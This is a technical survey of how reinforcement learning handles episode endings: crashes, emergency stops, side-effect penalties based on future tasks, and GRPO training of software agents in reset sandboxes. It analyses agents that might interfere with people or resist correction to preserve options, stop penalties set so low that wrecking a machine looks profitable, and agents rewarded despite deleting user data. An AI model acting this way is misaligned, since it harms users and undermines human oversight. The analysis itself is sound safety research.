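The first part of the value, the average reward divided by 1 − γ, is the same for every state, so it can't help the agent choose an action, but it makes up most of the value when γ is close to 1. In one example, an agent moves round a loop of three states and earns 3 on one of the moves and nothing on the others. The average reward is 1, and at γ = 0.99 the states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After centering, they are worth 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. A 2% error in a network's estimates can change the order of the uncentered values, but not the order of the centered ones.

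Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks without terminations. This adds a large common part to the value of every state without changing the best policy, but nearly every algorithm performed far worse. Centering the rewards made the algorithms insensitive to the added constant.

A crash in ReBound covers several steps at once, so Honda and colleagues subtract the average reward for each of them. The total weight, allowing for discounting, is

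(1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ)

With L = 39 this is 32.4. If the average reward is 0.3, steady driving at the limit has a value of 0 after centering, and the crash has a value of −3 − 32.4 × 0.3 = −12.7. The crash is therefore 12.7 worse than steady driving, as it was without centering. Subtracting the average only once would reduce the difference to 3.3, the same as under the time-out rule.

In ReBound, centering lowers every value by the same constant, which is harmless because no state is terminal. With termination, centering changes the task, because adding a constant to the reward changes the incentives whenever the agent's actions can end the episode. If the estimated average is 0.3, a car at the speed limit loses nothing by crashing except the explicit penalty. If the estimate is negative, subtracting it acts as an alive bonus. The version with reward centering alone therefore changed the incentives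 as well as the scale of the values. It crashed less often than the version with ordinary termination but settled into driving slowly, at 0.59 m/s on LabTrack-Sim.

### The real car and a second algorithm

Honda and colleagues trained the real car once with termination and once with ReBound, for up to 900 short episodes each. They tested the final policies from ten positions, first with the recovery controller switched on for 500 steps and then with each run ending at the first collision.

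| Method | Return with recovery | Speed with recovery | Return to first collision | Speed to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning controller | 1.7 | 0.40 m/s | 8.6 | 1.56 m/s |
| Termination | 3.9 | 1.36 m/s | 2.2 | 1.22 m/s |
| ReBound | 68.3 | 2.00 m/s | 73.3 | 2.01 m/s |

The car trained with ReBound improved sharply after about 600 episodes and later completed consecutive laps, while the car trained with termination improved only slightly and was still colliding late in training. The gap is large, but ReBound's returns varied widely between starting positions, with standard deviations of 56 and 61. Each method was also trained only once, so it is unclear how much of the gap was due to chance.

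Honda and colleagues then moved the ReBound car to a longer track and continued training. It drove an average of 20.5 meters per test run, about half of the roughly 40-meter lap, compared with 5.6 meters for the planning controller.

ReBound had mixed results with SAC. It raised average return from 7.1 to 14.1 on LabTrack-Sim and from 177.4 to 185.6 on MoscowRaceway, but lowered it from 256.5 to 186.8 on Oschersleben, where ordinary SAC did better than any version of TD-MPC2. Honda and colleagues note that SAC's policy directly follows the slope of the critic's estimates, while TD-MPC2 uses the critic only to value the end of a short plan. They leave a fuller explanation to future work.

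### How the critics blurred a crash

Honda and colleagues checked what the critics had learned by running the termination policy 3,456 times on LabTrack-Sim, for 1,000 steps each, and comparing the critics' estimates with the returns that followed.

Far from a crash, the full return was about 26. Just before a crash it fell by only about a third, because the car recovered and drove on, while the return that stops at the crash fell almost to zero. The termination critic was supposed to learn this steep drop but produced a much flatter curve, so its estimates hardly distinguished a car about to crash from one at a safe distance. ReBound's critic followed the full return, its own target, more closely. The runs came from the termination policy, so the comparison should have favored the termination critic.

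Neural networks tend to smooth over sudden changes between similar inputs, but a few centimeters or a slightly higher speed can decide whether the car touches the wall. Honda and colleagues conclude that ReBound has an easier target to learn rather than a more efficient way of learning. The critic may have largely smoothed away the hidden penalty where it should have deterred crashes, which would explain why the cars trained with termination crashed so often.

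A second test varied the length of recovery. Honda and colleagues took the same recorded runs, changed every recovery to a chosen length between 30 and 640 steps, and trained new, smaller critics without reward centering. For 374 crashes not used in training, they measured how much of the value after recovery remained in the estimate for the action that caused the crash:

retained share = (estimated value of the action − crash reward)/(γ × return after recovery)

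The correct share of later value to retain is 0 for termination and γ raised to the number of recovery steps for ReBound. With γ = 0.99 and 30 recovery steps, the correct share is 0.74, and the ReBound critic retained 0.80. With 640 steps, the correct share is about 0.002, but the critic still retained 0.31. Honda and colleagues present the decline from 0.80 to 0.31 as confirmation that the critic takes recovery time into account. The share should fall as recovery takes longer, but for long recoveries the critic retained far too much.

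Termination would probably not have corrected this error. With 640 recovery steps, the two targets are almost identical, and the critics trained on the same batches from the same starting weights. The termination critic should therefore have retained a similar share of the later value, although its target includes none. In this test, neither rule produced a critic that predicted the loss of nearly all later value after a crash, though larger networks might do better.

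Honda and colleagues assume that the car can recover from every collision, and they leave irrecoverable failures to future work. Their formula covers such failures in principle, because γ^L approaches zero as L grows and the target becomes the same as for termination. But each training example ends with the state in which the learned policy next takes over, and a car with a broken axle never reaches such a state, so the crash would be missing from the data. Ending the experiment wouldn't set the future value to zero either, because Honda and colleagues treat that as a truncation.

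### Collisions and falls in other robots

A program can let a robot continue after a collision and still mark the collision as terminal for the critic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* with robots that learn to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Standard training resets the scene at every collision, which removes the robot from the places where it needs practice. They allow K collisions before a reset, so after the first collision the robot stays where it is and tries again. The critic's target for every collision is the penalty of −10, with no estimate of future reward added. They also discard the next step if it is free of collisions, so that the critic doesn't learn to value the position after a collision as an ordinary starting point.

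They keep collisions terminal so that the full penalty stays with the action that caused the collision, undiluted by later rewards, and because any collision counts as failure in the test. With K = 2, the robots reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than with standard training. In an unfamiliar simulated environment, their final success rate was 80%, compared with 74% for standard training. With K = 50, the robots did worse than with standard training throughout, because a stuck robot filled the data with nearly identical collisions.

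Honda and colleagues note that without resets, this critic's target is the same as under ordinary termination. But the hidden penalty probably does less harm in navigation. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, so apart from small rewards for progress, termination can discard at most about as much reward as the explicit penalty subtracts. In the racing example, it discards nearly seven times as much.

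*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of target for walking robots. A recovery controller takes over when a robot's height or tilt leaves a safe range, usually well before a fall. If it steadies the robot in k steps, the value at the moment it took over is γ^k V(s′), where s′ is the state in which the learned policy resumes. If the robot falls, the value is γ^(k−1) times a one-time failure reward, with nothing afterwards. For example, suppose V(s′) is 100, γ is 0.99, recovery takes 38 steps and 8.7% of recoveries end in a fall, the rate measured for the four-legged Ant. The average value of leaving the safe range is then 0.913 × 68.3 = 62, excluding the failure reward. If data collection stops during a recovery, the program provisionally counts it as a success and bootstraps, which is slightly too optimistic because some recoveries end in a fall.

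Compared with ordinary PPO, the method reduced the average number of falls over ten training runs per robot from 3,899 to 15 for HalfCheetah, from 37,600 to 866 for Ant and from 17,458 to 830 for the Go1 robot dog. Rewards were as high or higher. The new value rule accounts for only part of the improvement. On HalfCheetah, adding it raised the reward from 1,982 to 3,870 over five runs, but the same version averaged only 2,608 over ten runs. On Ant, most of the improvement came from training the policy to imitate the recovery controller's successful recoveries.

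The robots also fell while the recovery controllers were being trained. Counting those falls reduces the improvement from roughly 255-fold to 21-fold for HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 2-fold for Ant, and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold for Go1. With poor recovery controllers, a two-legged robot fell about three times as often as with ordinary PPO.

Dropping termination doesn't always reduce accidents. In the experiments described in the previous section, Wan and colleagues gave a penalty of 10 for each fall but let the return continue across the reset. This was in effect the time-out rule, since getting up took no time. Robots trained this way usually fell more often than robots trained with termination. With SAC, Hopper fell 52 times in 10,000 steps instead of 11, and the two-legged Walker2d fell 91 times instead of 24, though both earned slightly more reward. HalfCheetah improved on both measures,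 with 0.3 falls instead of 6.7 and about 50% more reward.

### An emergency stop that costs too much

An emergency stop can also end an episode without ending the task. In the lunar lander experiment from the first section, Pronovost and colleagues marked zero-reward stops as terminations, and the agent learned to prioritize avoiding stops over landing.

The experiment checked a method for improving an imperfect policy when nobody can write down the true reward. A supervisor watches the agent and can only stop it. In most tests, the supervisor was a program that stopped the agent when an action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount. Each stop gives a reward of −1, and the agent also loses value for departing from its original policy. Without the −1, only the incentive to keep the original policy remains, so further training should have left the policy unchanged.

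Termination removes all later terms from the agent's objective, and their sign affects whether the agent learns to seek or avoid termination, as with the agents that seek or avoid death. In the idealized version of the method, an agent that follows its original policy incurs no penalty for departing from it, so its value is 0 whether or not the episode ends. The practical version automatically adjusts a bonus for random actions and approximates the original policy's probabilities, so the terms may not cancel. The agent avoided stops, which suggests that the terms were positive on balance. If they had been negative, termination could have taught it to seek stops.

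When Pronovost and colleagues recorded stops as truncations instead, the target became

−e + γV(s′)

where e is 1 if the supervisor stopped the agent and 0 otherwise. If s′ is worth 100, the target is 99 without a stop and 98 with one, so a stop costs 1, as intended. Under termination the target would be −1 and the stop would cost 100.

The size of this penalty matters because a policy can avoid stops without doing the task. In one test, the supervisor stopped the lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. An earlier method, which rewards only avoiding stops, learned to stay away from the ground altogether. The new method learned to land because the original policy still influenced it, but an exaggerated penalty for stops overwhelms that influence.

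### What truncation hides when the stop comes too late

Treating an emergency stop as truncation gives the right target if the supervisor presses stop before anything breaks. If the stop follows lasting damage, the target includes future rewards that the agent can no longer earn.

In the machine example, wrecking the machine gives a reward of 10. Suppose the supervisor responds by pressing stop, which carries a penalty of 1. The wrecked state has a value of 0, so the correct target is 10 − 1 + 0 = 9, compared with 100 for keeping the machine running. But if every wreck leads to an immediate stop, the critic never learns the value of the wrecked state, just as when wrecks happen only at a time limit. If it values the wreck like a working machine, the target becomes 10 − 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 108. The agent then appears to gain 8 by wrecking the machine, when it actually loses 91. The stop penalty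 is the only part of the damage that is certain to be included in the critic's target, and a designer who chose it to mark a minor correction will have set it far too low.

Pronovost and colleagues tested late stops, but each new episode began with an intact lander, so no damage carried over. They delayed the supervisor by up to 64 steps, which made it harder to tell which action had caused the stop. Their agent still landed successfully about 99% of the time, while the success rate of the earlier method fell from 62% to 2%.

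They also tested mistaken stops, which cut off the experience that would have followed. The agent succeeded 91% of the time when a mistaken stop was 90% likely during an episode of normal length, and 61% of the time when one was 99% likely. Truncation keeps the value of later states in the target, but the agent can learn that value only from episodes that reach those states.

A program could choose the target based on the machine's condition after the stop. If the machine is undamaged, the program can treat the stop as a truncation. If repairs take L steps, it can multiply the value of the repaired machine by γ^L, as ReBound does for the car, and subtract the repair cost. If nobody can repair the machine, the later value should be zero. The stop signal e is 1 in all three cases, so someone has to inspect the machine and record its condition.

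## Counting the tasks that could still follow an episode

When a robot finishes its task, the episode ends and the learning rule counts future reward as zero, whatever state the robot leaves its surroundings in. Suppose it broke a vase while crossing a room. Bootstrapping from the last state wouldn't account for the damage, because the finished task gives no further reward whether or not the vase is broken. The vase matters only for other tasks people may want done in the room later.

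Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, make the final state's value depend on these later uses. They treat the current task as the first of two in the same environment, with no reset in between. The agent doesn't know what the second task will be, so it earns an extra reward for being able to do many possible tasks. The designer then doesn't have to list everything the agent must not break. The paper calls unnecessary changes of this kind side effects.

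### What the final state is still worth

In each state s, the agent receives the task reward plus an auxiliary reward:

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

The sum runs over all the possible later tasks i, and the symbols have these meanings:

- F(i) is the probability that task i comes next.
- Vᵢ(s) is the value of task i to an agent that starts it in state s and performs it as well as possible. Each later task pays 1 for reaching a particular goal state and nothing otherwise, so its value is γⁿ if the goal is n steps away and 0 if the goal is out of reach.
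- β is the weight of later tasks relative to the current one.
- D(s) is 1 if s ends the current task and 1 − γ if it doesn't.

When the task ends, D is 1, so the final state is worth β times the average value of the later tasks instead of the usual zero. This value can't be negative. The method raises the value of final states that leave later tasks possible, but a final state that rules out every later task is still worth 0.

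The smaller weight on the other steps comes from reading γ as the probability that the current task continues. At each step there is a chance of 1 − γ that it stops and the next task begins from the current state. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted weights add up to

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) + γ^T = 1

If nothing the agent does affects the later tasks, it collects the same total auxiliary reward however long the episode lasts, whereas an alive bonus adds up to more in a longer episode. If the agent received the auxiliary reward only at the end, it would have a reason to finish early, and an agent that never finished could break things without penalty.

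Valuing the final state also removes the incentive to wreck the machine on the last step before a deadline. If a working machine is worth U at the end and a wreck is worth nothing, the target for running the machine is 1 + 0.99U, which is more than the 10 for wrecking it when U exceeds 9.1.

### A vase on the short route

Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching the far side of a room, with γ at 0.99. The short route takes four steps and breaks a vase on the second. The long route takes six steps and leaves the vase whole. There are ten equally likely later tasks, and β is 1. Nine of the tasks don't involve the vase and are equally easy from anywhere in the room, so they add the same amount to both routes. The tenth is to put flowers in the vase. It takes ten steps from anywhere, so it is worth 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 while the vase is whole and 0 afterwards. Leaving out the nine other tasks, the returns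 are:

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for crossing the room | 0.9606 | 0.9415 |
| Flower task, before the final state | 0.0018 | 0.0053 |
| Flower task, in the final state | 0 | 0.0851 |
| Total | 0.9624 | 1.0319 |

Without the auxiliary reward, the robot breaks the vase to gain 0.019. Adding the reward makes the long route better for any β above 0.22, but that threshold would rise to 22 if the flower task were one of 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues reduce this dilution by using every state of the environment as a goal, with equal probability. If the vase can be either whole or broken, about half of all states include a whole vase, and breaking it makes all of those states unreachable.

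β can also be too high. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), one reviewer worried that an agent would never cook breakfast because it might need the eggs for a cake. Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β at which the agent still completes its current task. This requires trying out several values, and no single β is sure to permit the necessary damage and prevent the rest.

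A simpler method rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state, which is the same formula with a single later task. An omelette requires broken eggs, so the agent loses this reward as soon as it starts cooking, and setting the kitchen on fire would not reduce its reward any further.

### A reason to stop other people

The auxiliary reward falls whenever a later task becomes impossible, whoever causes it. When a person eats a meal, every later task that involves the food becomes impossible, and the agent can prevent this by taking the food away first.

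A two-state example in the paper shows how strong this incentive is. A person will eat the food on a plate at the first step unless the robot holds them off, which it can do for as long as it likes. There are two equally likely later tasks, one that needs the food and one that needs an empty plate. At γ = 0.99, doing nothing earns an auxiliary return of 0.495β from the first step on, while holding the person off earns 0.985β because the robot could still do either task. The robot would leave the person alone only if the task that needs the food were at most a hundredth as likely as the other.

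Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. They say it exists if an agent with no task reward could earn more auxiliary reward by departing from a default course of action, such as doing nothing. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna added that an agent with this incentive might try to gain control of its environment to keep people from removing options.

Interference can be the best policy for an agent that is simply unsure of its goal. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that learns its true task with probability p at each step. Until then, its best policy maximizes

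(1 − p) × expected reward now + p × expected value of the best policy once it knows the task

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Krakovna and colleagues' basic reward is approximately a special case, which supports spreading it over all the steps. But the formula contains no allowance for changes that other people make. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximizes its own options may prevent people from correcting it.

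### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add a baseline policy, which represents the default course of action. When the agent has taken T steps, the program works out which state the baseline policy would have reached after T steps from the same start. It then imagines two agents attempting the later task, one from the real state and one from the baseline state. The real agent gets credit only when both have reached the goal. If they need n and n′ steps, the value of the task becomes

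γ^max(n, n′)

If the person would have eaten the food by default, the imagined second agent never reaches a goal that requires the food, so that task is worth 0 whether or not the robot takes the food away. In the two-state example, holding the person off now earns 0.490β, less than the 0.495β for doing nothing. The vase is still protected because it would have stayed whole by default. The agent also gets no credit for making a later task easier than it would have been.

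This works because the larger of n and n′ is never below n′, so no policy can earn more than the baseline policy at any step, and therefore none can earn more in total. The proof assumes that actions have fixed results. It also gives every step the weight 1 − γ, so it covers only episodes that never end.

An agent that can end its episode may still gain by departing from the default. Suppose the person will eat the food at step 8, and a later task that needs the food has a constant value until then. An agent that does nothing collects this value for eight steps, with a total weight of 1 − 0.99⁸ = 0.077. If it can end the episode at step 4, the comparison stops while the food is still there and the total weight is 1. The agent therefore earns 13 times as much by rushing to end the episode, though it has no reason to take the food.

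Chance events are a more serious problem. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Their algorithm samples the real and baseline outcomes independently. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent holds the person back, the vase always survives in reality, so the probability rises to 0.9 and the agent gains by interfering. The gain disappears if both outcomes use the same random numbers, so that the person knocks over the vase in both or in neither. This can be done in a simulator, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do it in the real world.

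### Results in five gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method with Q-learning on small maps. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it, and the agent has an unrelated goal. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path. In Box, the quickest route to the goal pushes a box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The two coin tasks have two or three boxes and the same number of coins, and the agent can collect the coins faster by jamming the boxes against walls.

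The table gives the average number of interferences per episode for Sushi and the average number of side effects per episode for the other tasks. "Exact" agents stored every value in a lookup table. The others used a neural network that estimates a state's value for reaching a given goal.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
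| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Later tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Later tasks, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Later tasks with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return to the start failed wherever the task made returning impossible. In Box, the agent ends up on the far side of the box whichever way it pushes. In the coin tasks, the coins disappear when the agent collects them. We can learn little from the zero for this reward in Sushi, because the agent can't get back to the start there either, so the reward was always 0.

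The exact agents with a baseline made no mistakes, but they ran out of memory on the task with three coins. The network could handle that task, but it caused about one side effect per episode, a third as many as an agent with no auxiliary reward.

### Who chooses the later tasks

Another NeurIPS reviewer imagined a robot walking through a museum and thought it would need a separate later task for each statue. Using whole states as goals largely answers this, because a goal state in which every statue is intact covers all of them at once. But each additional broken statue rules out fewer goals, so an agent that has already broken several has little reason to spare the rest. If every combination of whole and broken statues is an equally likely goal, breaking one statue rules out half the goals, breaking a second rules out another quarter, and breaking the tenth rules out only 0.1% of the original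 total.

Giving every future task equal probability is also a judgment about what matters. Krakovna told AXRP that a useful measure of side effects probably can't be independent of human values. For instance, a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool matters only if someone wanted that particular water. She suggested giving more weight to likely or important tasks, and describing states as coarsely as possible without losing the differences people care about.

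For household robots, a language model can list the tasks that could still follow an episode. *Anticipate & Act* (2025) uses one to predict upcoming chores from a few example routines, and *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026) uses one to pick the next four tasks from 240 household actions. These predictions cover ordinary chores, so they would not protect an object that nobody uses in a routine, such as a family photograph.

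*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a different objection, that the method preserves the agent's own options and not other people's, because Vᵢ(s) is the value of a task when the agent performs it. A robot that can climb over a blocked doorway loses very little by blocking it, even if the people in the house can no longer get through.

### What counts as doing nothing

A NeurIPS reviewer also questioned the baseline, pointing out that a self-driving car that does nothing never gets anywhere. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline only has to represent what happens by default, not be safe or useful. Bad outcomes of doing nothing are not the agent's side effects. But they assume somebody supplies the baseline, and it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean for a car already moving at speed.

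The starting point of the baseline matters too. Earlier methods restarted it at every step, using what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. Krakovna and colleagues show the weakness of this with an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They therefore run the baseline from the beginning of the episode, when the door was shut and the vase was safe.

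This can lead the agent to undo its own work. Suppose it earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls off the end. By default the vase would have broken, so after collecting the reward the agent has an incentive to put it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding every state in which the vase is whole, which requires the designer to specify which effects belong to the task. For an agent that runs for months, a comparison with a world in which it never acted also becomes less and less relevant. Krakovna told AXRP that she had no satisfying answer, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) also lists the choice of baseline as difficult in practice.

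### Tests at larger scale

Valuing every goal from every state requires a million values in an environment with only 1,000 states, so the larger tests have used related methods that need fewer.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. Its method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action for changing how much of some other reward the agent could collect, compared with doing nothing at that step. The method needed only one such reward, which a network generated from random exploration without any knowledge of the task. The task reward ignored disturbed green cells, which the paper counted as side effects.

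In the task with the most random change, Turner and colleagues' agent caused 39% as many side effects as ordinary PPO and earned 11% more reward. In three calmer tasks it caused 28%, 63% and about 75% as many, and in the 63% case it also earned less reward. An agent trained with a crude penalty for any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects in two of the calmer tasks, but usually earned nothing in the random one. All the agents were tested on the maps they had trained on. Turner and colleagues' method applies its penalty at each step and puts no value on the final state, so these results support the general idea more than Krakovna and colleagues' formula.

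Robot planning has a closer counterpart. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, choose the final state s′ that minimizes

cost of reaching s′ + Σᵢ P(i) × cost of task i starting from s′

where P(i) is the probability that task i comes next. A neural network estimates the second term. In a simulated world of colored blocks, this reduced the total cost of a series of tasks by 5%. The environment carried over from one task to the next, so the robot actually paid for the state it had left behind.

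Talukder, Phillips and Stein (2026), in *Courteous Anticipation*, extended the sum to the later tasks of every robot that shares the space, which partly answers the objection about whose options count. In their simulated restaurant, only the cleaner can wash dishes. A cleaner that considers only its own later tasks leaves a dirty bowl on the counter, and the cook then has to ask for help. Counting all three robots' later tasks reduced costs by 20.5% compared with planning each task alone, and by 6.7% compared with counting only each robot's own later tasks. In a simulated home with two robots, the reductions were 10.4% and 4.5%. Planning with learned estimates was seven times faster than with exact calculation, and the plans were almost as good. Talukder and colleagues have yet to try the method on physical robots.

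These planners have no baseline policy, and one of their main benefits comes from behavior that a baseline would discourage. When Talukder and colleagues gave the cleaner spare time and no task, it washed dishes for the others, which reduced the average time for a task from 507 to 263 seconds. By Krakovna and colleagues' definition this is interference, because the cleaner had no task and departed from the default to make later tasks easier. It is welcome in a restaurant because the list of possible later tasks contains only ones the staff want done. If the list contained every reachable state, the same planner would have a reason to stop customers from eating, because eating the food would make some of those states unreachable.

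Language-model agents can also make lasting changes, for example by deleting files or sending messages. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for such effects when evaluating these agents and seldom when training them.

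## Language-model agents in sandboxes that are always reset

A language-model agent that repairs software can delete a database or overwrite a colleague's work, but it usually trains in a sandbox, where such damage doesn't last. The sandbox is an isolated copy of a computer's files and programs, which the training program discards after each attempt at a task. Many of these agents also train without a critic, a model that estimates future reward, so damage cannot lower that estimate. Training discourages an action only if it lowers the score that the attempt receives before the reset.

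### A fresh container for every attempt

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a typical training run. The developers trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, on about 4,500 programming tasks. Each task came with a Docker image, a stored snapshot of a software project from which a computer can start any number of identical sandboxes, called containers. In each round of training, the model made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, so 512 containers ran at once. The agent could run shell commands, search the code, edit files and submit its work. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the changed code passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Over 200 rounds, the share of problems the model solved on a standard benchmark rose from 23% to 42%.

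The grader may never examine the container in which the agent worked. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts the agent's changes as a patch, a list of added and deleted lines, then applies it to the original project and runs the tests there. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, the documentation of another training framework, describes grading the patch in a fresh container. This prevents leftovers from the agent's work from distorting the tests, but it also prevents the grader from detecting damage outside the patch. The patch shows whether the agent deleted one of the project's source files, but not whether it wiped a database or emptied a home directory outside the project. The evidence of that damage disappears with the container.

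### Scores relative to the group

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. *DAPO* (2025), which builds on GRPO, explains that it drops the critic used in PPO and compares several attempts at the same task with each other:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group)/standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token (word fragment) the model wrote during an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

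GRPO's formula contains no γV(s′), so there is no future value to keep or remove when an attempt ends. In the machine example, wrecking the machine looked bad because the critic assigned a working machine a value of 100. GRPO has no critic to assign that value, but damage still counts if it makes the agent fail the task or if the grader checks for it before the reset.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task. Three solve it carefully, two solve it but delete a user's data along the way, and three reach a limit before the agent submits anything. The grader checks only the patch, and attempts that were cut off score 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the advantages are:

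- (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77 for all five successes
- (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.29 for the three cut-off attempts

The commands that deleted the data get the same +0.77 as the careful work, so training makes the agent more likely to repeat them.

Together AI and Song et al. both use a variant that compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Careful and destructive successes still get the same advantage, now +0.43, and failures get −0.71.

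### Attempts that run out of room

An attempt can run out of tokens, turns or time. When such a limit exists only for training, the learner should bootstrap from the critic's value estimate for the last state. GRPO has no critic, so the designer has to choose a score for the unfinished attempt and decide whether the model should learn from it.

The simplest choice is to count an attempt cut off at the turn limit as a failure. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) goes further and gives −1 to an agent that reaches the limit without submitting an answer, to teach it when it has enough information to stop searching. A wrong answer earns about 0, so the agent also has a reason to guess before its turns run out. In the eight-attempt example, scoring the cut-offs −1 instead of 0 would change nothing, because the rewards would still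 take only two values and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

Counting cut-offs as failures can penalize a model for sound reasoning that it had no tokens left to finish. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) notes that this is a particular problem early in training on complex tasks. *DAPO* tested two remedies on competition mathematics. The first, overlong filtering, leaves cut-off answers out of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so the model learns nothing from them. Adding it to plain GRPO raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 30% to 36%.

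The second remedy is a penalty that grows with length. It is zero for answers of up to 16,384 tokens, then rises steadily to 1 at the limit of 20,480 tokens. A correct answer normally earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. Adding this penalty, after one other change, raised the score from 38% to 41%. Because the penalty is gradual, the model can learn from it that an answer is getting close to the limit, which it can't learn from a cut-off.

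Later experiments suggest that the benefit of filtering depends on how tight the length limit is. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained a model on mathematics in stages with increasing limits. Filtering helped in the first stage, when the limit was about 8,000 tokens, but hurt in the last, when it was about 32,000. This is probably because a short limit cuts off many good answers, while an answer still unfinished after 32,000 tokens has more often gone wrong.

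*VL Norm* (2025) added each remedy to the rest of the DAPO method and trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle, but neither remedy helped. Filtering produced the longest answers, probably because answers over the limit were no longer penalized. The length penalty produced the shortest answers, which limited exploration and performance.

### The same choice for software agents

Together AI extended filtering to agents with "compact filtering", which leaves an attempt out of the loss if it reaches the maximum context length (the amount of text the model can take into account), the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute time limit. In a test on a smaller model, this prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. According to Together AI, an agent may fix the bug within ten steps without realizing it, then change random files. If the tests still pass, rewarding the attempt would reinforce the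 random changes too. With compact filtering, the agent earns a reward only if it deliberately submits its work. But an agent that changes random files and then submits is still rewarded if the tests pass.

Song and colleagues got the opposite result. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ran out of tokens or turns, often because the agent kept writing and rewriting tests instead of submitting. When these attempts received a reward of 0, the average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. Training also collapsed when they left these attempts out of the loss, as Together AI had done. They attribute the difference to their harder data and to their starting model, which had already learned from many successful examples.

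They then tested the unfinished patches and found that 24.3% of the cut-off attempts had solved the task. To fix this, they submitted the agent's current work automatically when it reached a limit, and gave half the usual reward if the tests passed. With this rule, training was stable. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the model's score on the benchmark from 57.8% to 61.4%.

If one of the three cut-off attempts in the example had solved the task, their version of the advantage would give it 0.5 − 5/7 = −0.21 and the other two −0.79 each. If all seven other attempts had failed, the successful one would get +0.5. Like bootstrapping, automatic submission gives the last state a value based on its contents, but it counts only the work already done. A half-finished repair that needed five more steps still earns 0.

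Song and colleagues also tell the agent after each turn how many turns remain. An agent needs to know this when a turn limit is part of the task, as it often is, because users and benchmarks impose limits too. In their work the limit was 150 turns in both training and testing, so a low score for running out of turns is correct. The remaining problem is how to encourage partial progress.

If the training algorithm has a critic, as PPO does, it can bootstrap at the cut-off. If the critic estimates a 30% chance that the agent would have gone on to solve the task, the target for the last step is 0.3 instead of 0, ignoring discounting. As with any time limit, this estimate is unreliable if no training attempt runs past the limit.

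### What filtering may throw away

Attempts that are cut off are more likely than others to have gone wrong, because failed attempts tend to be longer. Together AI compared successful and failed attempts in three sets of software tasks and found that the failed ones took 18% to 28% more steps on average. In one set, they took 72.0 steps against 56.2. An attempt can go wrong because the agent broke something it needed. For example, an agent that deletes a configuration file on step 20 may spend the next 130 steps trying to get the project to start again.

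If cut-offs score 0, that attempt gets an advantage of −1.29 in the example, which makes the deletion less likely. If the filter removes the attempt, the deletion has no effect on training. Filtering may remove many of the attempts in which damage had consequences inside the sandbox, while successful attempts that caused damage elsewhere keep their full reward. This is an inference, because none of these experiments recorded how many cut-off attempts involved a damaged environment.

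Crashes raise a similar problem. Song and colleagues leave an attempt out of training if its container fails to start, which is sensible because the agent didn't cause the failure. They do the same for server errors. If an agent crashed the server by filling the disk or stopping a process the server depended on, the attempt could be left out under a rule like this, as if the hardware had failed.

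A program can also stop an attempt when the agent gets stuck and keep the steps before that point. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied tasks where an agent asks questions to find a hidden answer, such as a secret number. Once its beliefs about the problem drift too far from the truth, the agent repeats itself and makes no further progress. They model this stuck state as an absorbing region.

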